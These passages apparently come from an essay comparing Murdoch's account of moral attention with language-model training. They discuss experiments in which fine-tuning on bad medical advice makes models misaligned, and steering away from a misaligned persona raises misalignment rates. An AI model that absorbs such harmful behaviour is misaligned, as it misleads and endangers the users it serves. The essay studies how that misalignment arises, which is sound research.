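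People also learn morality from outside. M owes her concepts to her upbringing, and her parents may have rewarded her for using them well. But Murdoch is interested in how M uses those concepts when she has her own reasons to distrust her opinion of D and looks again. That second look could have confirmed that D was vulgar. In training, however, the answer to each example is fixed in advance. If the answer is unfair to someone, the loss falls as the model becomes more unfair, and training provides no opportunity to discover that the example was wrong.

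The developers' moral aim also seems to matter less than the argument for the analogy requires. Another of Epifano's experiments replaced a quarter of the bad medical advice with new answers, written by a language model, to everyday questions about subjects such as home improvement and bicycles. The instructions for writing these answers asked for those of a careful, honest assistant that avoids harm in one version and were neutral in the other. Misalignment rates differed by less than one percentage point between the two versions. The quality of the answers may account for most of the effect, whether or not they were written with morality in mind.

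Steering a model along a moral direction during training can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt steered two models away from the misaligned persona while training them on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28% in the larger model and from about 24 to 50% in the smaller one, while steering in random directions did not raise the rate. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model learns harmful behaviour in a more distributed way when steering blocks one way of learning it. A developer who tried to train loving attention into a feed-forward block by steering it along one direction could run into the same difficulty.
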